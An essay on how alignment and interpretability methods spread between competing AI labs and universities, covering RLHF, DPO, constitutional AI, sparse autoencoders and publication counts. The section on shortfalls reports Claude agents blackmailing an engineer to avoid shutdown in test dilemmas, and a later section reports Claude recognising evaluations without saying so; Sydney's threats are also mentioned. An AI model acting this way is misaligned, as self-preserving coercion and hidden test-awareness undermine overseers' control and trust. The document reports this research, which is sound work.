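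A group at Stanford University removed more of the machinery. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents a way to train on human preferences with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. With the drift penalty in place, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(*r*/β). Solving for the reward gives

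*r* = β × ln(π / π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The formula for preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. Researchers can therefore express the probability that a person prefers A to B using the language model's own probabilities, and train the model directly on the comparisons. The Stanford group's method matched or beat existing forms of RLHF with almost no adjustment of its settings. The group tested it partly on comparison data that OpenAI and Anthropic had released.

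OpenAI also developed ways to train models using written rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) explains how the company split its safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it contains judgemental language. An AI model checks which statements are true, and a formula turns the results into a safety reward, which OpenAI adds to a helpfulness score from a reward model. In December 2024 the company introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to think through safety policies before it answers.

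Public projects could use the published methods too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, whose developers aligned it with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. Two federal universities lead the initiative, so Apertus is a state-funded project that adopted a method a private company had invented.

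In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. The accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that a model needs to understand reasons to exercise good judgement in new situations. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers. Anthropic released the document under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. By September, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had turned it into separate scoring criteria whose weights a developer can adjust.

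The newest methods teach models to use principles rather than a fixed list of correct answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) pairs each training prompt with a randomly sampled constitution, so that the finished model can follow a new one that a user supplies. As in the original constitutional AI, the model drafts, criticises and revises its answer.

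### Where the methods still fall short

Training that works in conversation may not carry over to AI agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. Anthropic found this when it tested its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the safety training data, nearly all of which was conversations without tools.

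The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an agent resisting similar temptations, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. A dataset 28 times smaller, in which Claude advised users who faced dilemmas of their own, worked equally well. It also led to better behaviour on broader tests, whereas training on situations close to the test can hide a problem without solving it.

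In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement, but a 19% rate would still be unacceptable in a real agent. Anthropic tells readers of the constitution to remember the gap between what it intends and how its models behave.

AI judges, like human ones, may reward the wrong thing. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that AI feedback inherits many of RLHF's problems and adds the judge's own biases. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour that survives deliberative alignment to the model that existed before the safety training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports early success in using AI agents to carry out alignment training, but does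 not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. All of these methods judge what a model writes or does, which is one reason researchers are interested in interpretability.

### How much of this came from rivalry

The table pairs each work with a later one from another organisation that used it or developed a similar idea. The publication dates show how long methods took to spread.

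| Earlier work | Later work elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI, September 2020 | Bai and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2022 | 19 months |
| Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2022 | *Direct Preference Optimization*, Stanford, May 2023 | 14 months |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2022 | Lee and colleagues, Google, September 2023 | 9 months |
| Bai and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2022 | *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI, November 2024 | 23 months |

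These gaps measure the time between papers, so they may overstate how long a rival waited to use a method. OpenAI had already described rule-based reward models in its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, three months after Anthropic's paper, and may well have developed them independently.

Methods also spread when researchers changed jobs, and the names on the papers make this easy to trace.

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
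|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Tom Brown | RLHF for language models, OpenAI, 2019 | Constitutional AI, Anthropic, 2022 |
| Geoffrey Irving | RLHF for language models, OpenAI, 2019 | Sparrow, DeepMind, 2022 |
| Amanda Askell | InstructGPT, OpenAI, 2022 | Constitutional AI, Anthropic, 2022 |
| Jan Leike | The original RLHF paper, DeepMind, 2017 | InstructGPT, OpenAI, 2022, and *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic, 2026 |
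| Amelia Glaese | Sparrow, DeepMind, 2022 | Deliberative alignment, OpenAI, 2024 |

People who had worked together on RLHF at OpenAI helped build all three assistants of 2022, so the three rival labs did not invent them independently. The teams also borrowed openly from one another. Anthropic used OpenAI's summary data, and both OpenAI and DeepMind adopted Anthropic's description of a good assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, though DeepMind replaced "honest" with "correct".

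Progress in language models, rather than a race between labs, could explain why three assistants appeared within six months. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests but improved those with 13 billion parameters or more. Several labs had models of that size by 2022, so they could all get good results at about the same time.

Commercial demand had a clearer influence. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues argued that spending more on alignment was a better investment for those customers than training larger models. A seller with no competitors would have had much the same reason to please its customers.

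Anthropic developed constitutional AI mainly because it was dissatisfied with its own evasive assistant. Bai and colleagues noted that Sparrow's rules were somewhat similar to their principles, and they thanked Christiano and one of Sparrow's developers for their help. The paper appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon for ChatGPT's success to have prompted the research. Rivalry probably had more influence after that, when every company with a chatbot needed to make it pleasant and reliable.

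### RLHF's effect on capabilities

RLHF makes models more useful as well as less harmful, and AI feedback has had similar effects. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI judges were first used as a cheap substitute for human labellers and now help train models on tasks that have no checkable answer.

In January 2023, Christiano defended his decision to work on RLHF, arguing that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder problems, such as models that mislead the people who evaluate them. RLHF also shares many parts with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a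 few days. He did not think RLHF research was automatically good for safety, and said it should address real failures.

A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed strongly, arguing that RLHF had made ChatGPT commercially viable, that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that the result was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The commenter estimated that this had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked almost as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT owed more to its conversational format and to being easy to try. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later.

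In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened and insulted users. The reader took this as evidence of what happens to a product without RLHF, but the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was another commenter's guess.

Even the highest of these estimates, 16 weeks, would be worth accepting if RLHF brought useful safety methods forward by a year, but not if it brought them forward by only a month. Nobody in the exchange estimated the gain in safety, so the numbers cannot show whether RLHF lengthened or shortened the time between a safety method being ready and models needing it.

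If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues, that reduces its benefit to safety as well as the harm from speeding up AI. He also acknowledged that he had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on much smaller models than they turned out to need, so safety researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on something else.

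### What a single lab might have done

A single lab could have run the original 2017 project, and the OpenAI and DeepMind researchers would have found it easier to collaborate if they had shared an employer. The greater danger was that nobody would approve the project. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. Amodei, his manager, supported the project and persuaded him to use real people instead of simulated feedback. In a single lab, a manager who shared the majority view could have stopped it, though Böhm and colleagues' work suggests that a university would eventually have tried something similar.

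Researchers could not apply RLHF to language models until the models improved, and a lab with more computing power might have improved them sooner. OpenAI built GPT-2 on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. The safety research therefore depended on another company's capability research and its willingness to publish it. A single lab would not have needed to publish the design, but one of its own researchers would have had to invent it.

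A state lab would almost certainly have developed something like InstructGPT, since officials want a model to follow instructions as much as customers do. The training data would have been narrower unless the lab let the public use its models. A company selling to the public has a stronger reason to train for harmlessness, at least in the form of polite refusal. Intelligence analysts or weapons researchers might find refusals a nuisance, and a government that kept its models to itself would not have to worry about a rude chatbot embarrassing it. Polite refusal is only one part of safety, though.

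A single lab could have either sped up or slowed the work on written rules. DeepMind and Anthropic published different approaches three months apart. A single lab could have combined the careful tests of individual rules in DeepMind's Sparrow with Anthropic's cheap AI feedback, perhaps before either paper appeared. It could also have decided it didn't need two teams on one problem and kept Sparrow's approach, which relied on human judges and already worked fairly well.

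A secret lab would have been more likely to prevent *Direct Preference Optimization* than any other step. The Stanford group needed a published account of RLHF, language models that outsiders could train, and human comparisons to train them on. An open state lab could have provided all three and might have shared more than the companies did. A secret lab could have found the same shortcut only if someone on its staff had thought of it. Rival companies can cause the same loss by keeping their methods private.

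Anthropic is the hardest case to judge. Its founders were able to leave OpenAI and start a lab where they chose the research, and within two years they had published constitutional AI, a method for training harmless models that other companies went on to study. If one state lab had been the only place to train large models, they might have done the same work there with more computing power. They might also have lost the argument over priorities and been unable to pursue the idea elsewhere. Their papers cover work they did after leaving OpenAI, so they are not evidence of what the founders could have done under an employer they couldn't leave.

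## How interpretability research developed across companies and universities

Chris Olah has worked on interpretability at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, and some of his colleagues moved with him. Part of the field's early history is therefore the work of one group at three companies. These rivals all funded interpretability, although it has less commercial appeal than RLHF.

### From images to language models

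At Google, Olah and his colleagues studied a network that recognises objects in photographs. Each neuron in the network is a small unit that outputs a number, called its activation. Their method generates an image that gives a chosen neuron a high activation, to show what the neuron detects. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that early layers detect edges, and later layers build on these to detect textures, patterns and parts of objects.

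By March 2020 Olah was at OpenAI, where he, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) that networks contain meaningful features joined by understandable "circuits" of connections, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If they do, researchers can learn about one company's model by studying another's, or a small model that anyone can download.

Olah then moved to Anthropic, where *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Shan Carter, who had worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI, later joined Anthropic too. Neel Nanda left Anthropic and eventually joined Google DeepMind.

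### Superposition

Language models were hard to interpret because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small Anthropic model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so researchers could learn little about what the model was processing from seeing that neuron active.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated a possible cause called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this text is Korean", though the team found it hard to write a satisfactory definition and considered three. In superposition, each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons, which researchers call a direction.

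The team trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were usually absent, it began to store the others too, but the features then interfered somewhat with one another.

A simpler invented case has two neurons and three features. The table shows how much each feature, at a strength of 1, adds to each neuron's activation.

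| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 1 | 0 |
| Dialogue | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Korean text | −0.5 | −0.866 |

Dialogue at a strength of 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.732). The two activations together are enough to identify the feature, but neuron 1 alone is not, because all three features affect it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns them from a large sample of the model's activations. Its encoder converts the activations, **x**, into a list of feature strengths, **c**. Its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activations as **x̂**. In the version used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,

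**c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**) and **x̂** = *M*ᵀ**c**.

Each row of *M* is one feature's direction, **b** is a learned adjustment, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α × (sum of the strengths in **c**).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, weighted by α, is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using more features than necessary.

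Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table, with **b** at zero. Given the activations (−1, 1.732), it multiplies them by each direction and gets −1 for citation, 2 for dialogue and −1 for Korean. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, which is correct, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly.

Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would rebuild the same activations, because equal amounts of the three features cancel out. The reconstruction error is therefore the same for both answers. But the penalty is lower for the answer with a single feature, because its strength is 2, while the three strengths add up to 5.

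If the citation and dialogue features both have a strength of 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.866), and the encoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are the right features, but at half their actual strength. Superposition works best when few features are active at once.

Autoencoders for language models learn thousands or millions of features, each of which then has to be interpreted. Cunningham and colleagues automated this by having a language model read passages that activated a feature, write a description of it, and use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. Features received higher scores when these predictions were more accurate.

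### Near-simultaneous papers in 2023

Elhage and colleagues had listed this general approach, known as dictionary learning, as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Within months, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried it at a start-up called Conjecture. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, and were slightly surprised that a very simple autoencoder recovered those features. Their results on a real language model were less clear, but they published early so that others could build on the work in parallel.

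But Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith had to rewrite it. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* made the new code public and mentioned further replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken of Anthropic. Repeating the work had some value beyond confirmation, as one of the Conjecture researchers later recalled that Smith had found a flaw in the original set-up that made the sparsity penalty harder to adjust.

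Cunningham's team submitted its paper on 15 September 2023. The team's members came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. They studied two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The features they found scored better than single neurons and several older ways of dividing up activations, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's".

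Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) 19 days later. The researchers studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, but trained much larger autoencoders, with up to 131,072 features. They also trained a second model from a different random start and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests the autoencoders had found something more stable than neurons, at least in two models with the same design and training data.

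Bricken and colleagues also reported building models in which few neurons were active at a time, hoping that each neuron would have one meaning, but it usually didn't. They explained why using an example with one neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model must guess among three words for the other kinds, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

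The two teams had read the same papers and each other's drafts, so the closeness of the dates is not good evidence of independent discovery. Sharkey and colleagues thanked Bricken for comments, and Anthropic's team thanked Cunningham. Bricken and colleagues credited Conjecture with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options. The outsiders probably helped a leading lab choose sooner. Since Anthropic was already considering the method, they may have saved it months, but probably not years.

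### Larger autoencoders in 2024

It was still unclear whether the method would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues had calculated that one autoencoder for a layer of 10,000 neurons might need 20 billion parameters and cost more to train than the model itself.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Others concerned flattery, deception and security flaws in code. The team warned against reading too much into these, because a model can have a feature for lying without telling lies. Cunningham had joined the Anthropic team by then.

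The following month, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. OpenAI replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, a rule from a 2013 paper that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. With this and other changes, only 7% of the features were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest autoencoder. OpenAI's autoencoder was half the size but had about 15 million working features to Anthropic's 12 million, although the two companies were studying different models.

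Gao and colleagues also tested how much information an autoencoder loses. When they replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a measure earlier researchers had used, which made the loss look trivial.

Google DeepMind's main contribution was a set of autoencoders that outside researchers could use. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope* in August, with autoencoders for every layer of two open Google models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for some layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. They used another variant, JumpReLU, which ignores a feature until its strength passes a learned threshold. The high cost of training a full set had kept many outsiders from doing this research.

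Ideas spread quickly between these rivals. Anthropic published tests of TopK and of an earlier DeepMind design on its interpretability research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, in June 2024, the same month as OpenAI's paper. By comparison, related papers on RLHF and constitutional AI from different organisations came 9 to 23 months apart. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's short monthly notes take less time to produce than papers. Google DeepMind said these notes had inspired its own informal updates, which included replications and negative results.

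### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that a simpler tool, the linear probe, could not. The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful aim. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and gives a yes or no, using weights that researchers set from labelled examples.

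The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on others that used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wording meant to get around a model's refusals. It expected autoencoders to do well on this test because a detector that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts, and one using about 20 handled familiar kinds of prompts but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information.

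Smith and colleagues found autoencoders helpful for spotting faults in datasets, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. They decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority and turn to other topics, including comparing models and studying models with deliberately planted deception. They suspected that the field was putting too much effort into autoencoders, though they did not call the method useless.

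A team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder-based detectors with standard statistical methods on many datasets, and the standard methods did better on average. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how easily the team could have concluded the opposite, because promising results kept appearing and disappeared only when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative method. The two negative results were not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind worked on both.

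*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) added another warning when it reported interpretable features in transformers that had learned nothing. Some of the apparent meaning must therefore come from the text that researchers feed in, so an interpretable feature is not by itself evidence of something the model has learned.

### Tracing circuits and translating activations

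Anthropic continued its work on features in March 2025 by introducing circuit tracing, which graphs the features that lead from a prompt to the model's answer. It used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in May it released open-source tools so outsiders could trace circuits in open models. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) acknowledge in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that each graph explains only a single example, and that moving from there to an account of the whole model is a separate problem.

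OpenAI returned to the idea of building models to be easier to understand. In November 2025 it described small language models in which most connections between neurons had a weight of zero, and it found compact circuits in them for simple tasks. Anthropic's failed attempt two years earlier had instead limited how many neurons were active.

The most striking results of 2026 came from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description replaces a sparse autoencoder's list of features, so people can read the result directly. Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the negative study at MIT, was by then at Anthropic.

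The method can already help reveal that a model has noticed it is being tested. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions showed Claude recognizing an evaluation on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Claude mentioned this far less often in its answers. A description can help rebuild an activation and still contain invented details, so researchers need other evidence before they trust any single description.

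In July, Anthropic said that Claude has a small set of internal representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. This summary comes from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the company's research feed.

### How much of the work was repeated

The table covers the eight main studies of sparse autoencoders described above.

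| Study | Overlap with other work | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2022 | Older mathematics of sparse coding | Recovery of known features from artificial data |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Same main finding as Bricken and colleagues | Tests on multilayer language models, automated scoring |
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Same main finding as Cunningham and colleagues | Far larger autoencoders, matching features in two models |
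| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Scaling, as at OpenAI | Features in a commercial model, some relevant to safety |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | Scaling, as at Anthropic | Fewer dead features, better measures of quality |
| Lieberum and colleagues, August 2024 | Established methods | Free autoencoders for open models |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Same question as Smith and colleagues | Comparison with standard methods on many datasets |
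| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | Same question as Kantamneni and colleagues | Test on unfamiliar jailbreaks |

There were also at least five deliberate replications. Four, by Cunningham and Smith, by Bricken, by Shai, and by Robert Huben, repeated some of Conjecture's work. Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, repeated the main results of Bricken and colleagues on an open model, and Anthropic published his summary alongside its own paper.

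The thirteen efforts consist of five replications, three overlapping pairs, and two studies with no close counterpart. Every study in the table added something, including both studies in each pair, and the overlap was useful when the measures were unreliable. A new method needs more repetition when there are no known right answers to check it against than when it has a clear score.

Rivalry forced some of the duplication. Anthropic could not train an autoencoder on GPT-4, and OpenAI could not train one on Claude, so each had to develop its own large-scale system. A single lab with one frontier model would have needed only one such system. Because Conjecture's code was proprietary, outsiders had to rewrite a program that already existed. A lab with shared code would have avoided that work.

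### Diversity or herding

In 2024, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were all working on scaling sparse autoencoders. This was a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team and one of two main goals for DeepMind's. The companies used different activation rules and training recipes, but if the approach had been worthless, all three would have lost their investment.

Researchers want credit for being first, so the herding of 2024 may have come partly from competition for a single prize, which is the cause of herding in Dasgupta and Maskin's theory. A simpler explanation is that the researchers knew one another, read the same papers and thought this was the best idea available. Those reasons would apply just as strongly inside a state lab, so the herding is not good evidence for or against a monopoly.

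Later events favour competing labs somewhat more, because no single manager had to decide whether the whole field should stop. The labs drew different conclusions from roughly the same evidence. DeepMind moved staff to other questions, while Anthropic went on to trace circuits between features, and OpenAI tried sparse connections. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and presented a new version from the company's fellowship programme.

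A single lab could also have kept several options open. Anthropic investigated three approaches to superposition in 2022 and 2023 and dropped one when its experiments went badly, without needing a competitor to prompt the decision. A monopoly would have faced a harder test in 2025, when a director who read DeepMind's results could reasonably have cancelled all work on features and so lost whatever that work led to.

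### Whether the negative results saved effort

Anyone who wants to detect harmful prompts has good reason to try a linear probe before a more expensive autoencoder. Outsiders learned this only because DeepMind published findings that its team had not considered suitable for a paper. Nobody has counted the projects that researchers abandoned because of these findings.

Research continued despite these results. Later in 2025, Google released Gemma Scope 2, with autoencoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is among the studies that used it. In October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveyed a literature that was still growing. Some of the newer work is more sceptical. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) cites a February study that tested whether sparse autoencoders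 beat random baselines. This test would have been more useful before three companies scaled up the autoencoders.

This delay is a weakness of the episode. Researchers spent about two years improving reconstruction and sparsity before a major lab tried to compare the tool carefully, on a practical task, with an alternative that needs little compute. Competition did not make that comparison happen sooner, although several teams then made it at about the same time. Smith and colleagues cite other groups that had found similar problems when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer the models' behaviour.

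### Outsiders and open models

People outside the frontier companies carried out six of the thirteen efforts: three of the replications, Conjecture's original study, Cunningham's paper and the MIT comparison. Only the MIT comparison was based mainly at a university, and its team included DeepMind researchers. Much of the outside work came from non-profits, a start-up and people in training programmes. There was a fairly clear division of labour, in which outsiders were strong at trying the idea early and testing whether it was useful, while companies made it work on large models.

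None of those six efforts used a frontier model. Cunningham's team, for instance, used EleutherAI's open models. Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some charts, citing both safety and competition, so outsiders could not have repeated that study exactly even with enough money.

Shared tools reduce this disadvantage. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models by November 2026. It works with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders and announced a joint project with the MIT Media Lab in October. But public tools are useful only for models that outsiders can run, and outsiders depend on companies such as Google to release those models.

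A state monopoly lab could keep this outside research going by releasing smaller models and autoencoders for them, as Google did with Gemma Scope. If it classified everything, its staff could still scale up a promising method, but they would have to run the early experiments and sceptical tests themselves. For sparse autoencoders, people outside the frontier companies did much of both.

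## What competing companies publish and what they keep back

RLHF and interpretability both advanced partly because companies published work that competitors and outsiders could build on. But published work can't show how much safety research companies keep to themselves. Counts of papers, posts and staff give some idea, and current and former employees have described the unpublished work.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

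Machine learning researchers present much of their work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 survey used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers these conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
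| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. Together they contributed to at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total. DeepMind staff led 42 papers, and people from the training programme MATS led 48. The survey probably missed some affiliations, but most of the growth clearly came from outside these companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation, frontier company or funder on the survey's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available (16%) had such a link.

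Most of the people who write these papers would therefore keep their present jobs under a state monopoly lab. The monopoly could still slow their research, because frontier companies supply many of the models they study and the methods they build on.

The survey doesn't measure the companies' own output well, because it leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts. Anthropic, for example, published its main studies of sparse autoencoders on its own website. The survey found five papers on model organisms and nine on control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it has harmful aims), but researchers publish more on both topics outside these conferences.

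### Which problems the companies publish on

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one research approach.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better human feedback, including RLHF and constitutional AI | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
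| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models unlearn dangerous skills | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues consider three incentives for a company to fund an approach: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Human feedback helps with reputation and usefulness, so it is unsurprising that it ranks first at companies that sell chatbots.

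Interpretability's second place is more surprising because its commercial return is less obvious. This may be partly because interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, whereas a paper on robustness can show attackers which defences to beat. The count may therefore overstate interpretability's share of the companies' effort.

Delaney and colleagues expected work on model organisms, safety by design, and interacting systems to progress slowly without outside money. Their prediction about model organisms now looks doubtful. DeepMind's interpretability team has turned to models with planted deception, and Anthropic has posted an open-source model organism for practising audits. But Anthropic's work appeared as a blog post, so a repeat of the 2024 count would not include it.

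*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It found 383 from the same three companies plus Meta and Microsoft, and 795 from six leading American universities. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Citations measure attention rather than quality, and researchers may cite a company's paper just because they use its model. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that losing the companies' papers would hurt the field more than their number implies.

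Neither group paid much attention to what happens after a model's release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical or financial uses, and invented facts. The universities' low share is easier to excuse, because the companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports that such research needs. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons not to investigate or publicise problems that could hurt sales. A government could order companies to share this data with researchers without taking over any lab. A state lab that kept its models from the public would have much less of this data to share.

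### Company posts and start-ups

Another count covered 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards, all taken from the companies' own research pages. A language model was used to classify them by title as about safety or not. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

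The fall at Anthropic may not be real, because the count missed a separate alignment blog where the company publishes many of its safety posts. The DeepMind list also includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models.

A more basic problem is that companies keep most of their research on frontier capabilities private, so nobody can work out from their publications what share of their research is on safety. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 10 of the capability projects. Safety would make up two thirds of its published projects but only one fifth of all its projects.

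AI start-ups publish less research than the frontier labs' reputation suggests. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a July 2026 preprint by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team. They searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025, counting only those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. They found 2,077 such papers, including 688 preprints, but more than half of the companies had none that met this standard.

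OpenAI received almost 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. A company's publishing record can evidently depend on very few people. The study covers all AI research, not just safety, and leaves out public companies such as Google. It also ignores blog posts and technical reports, which many AI firms prefer because peer review can take months or years.

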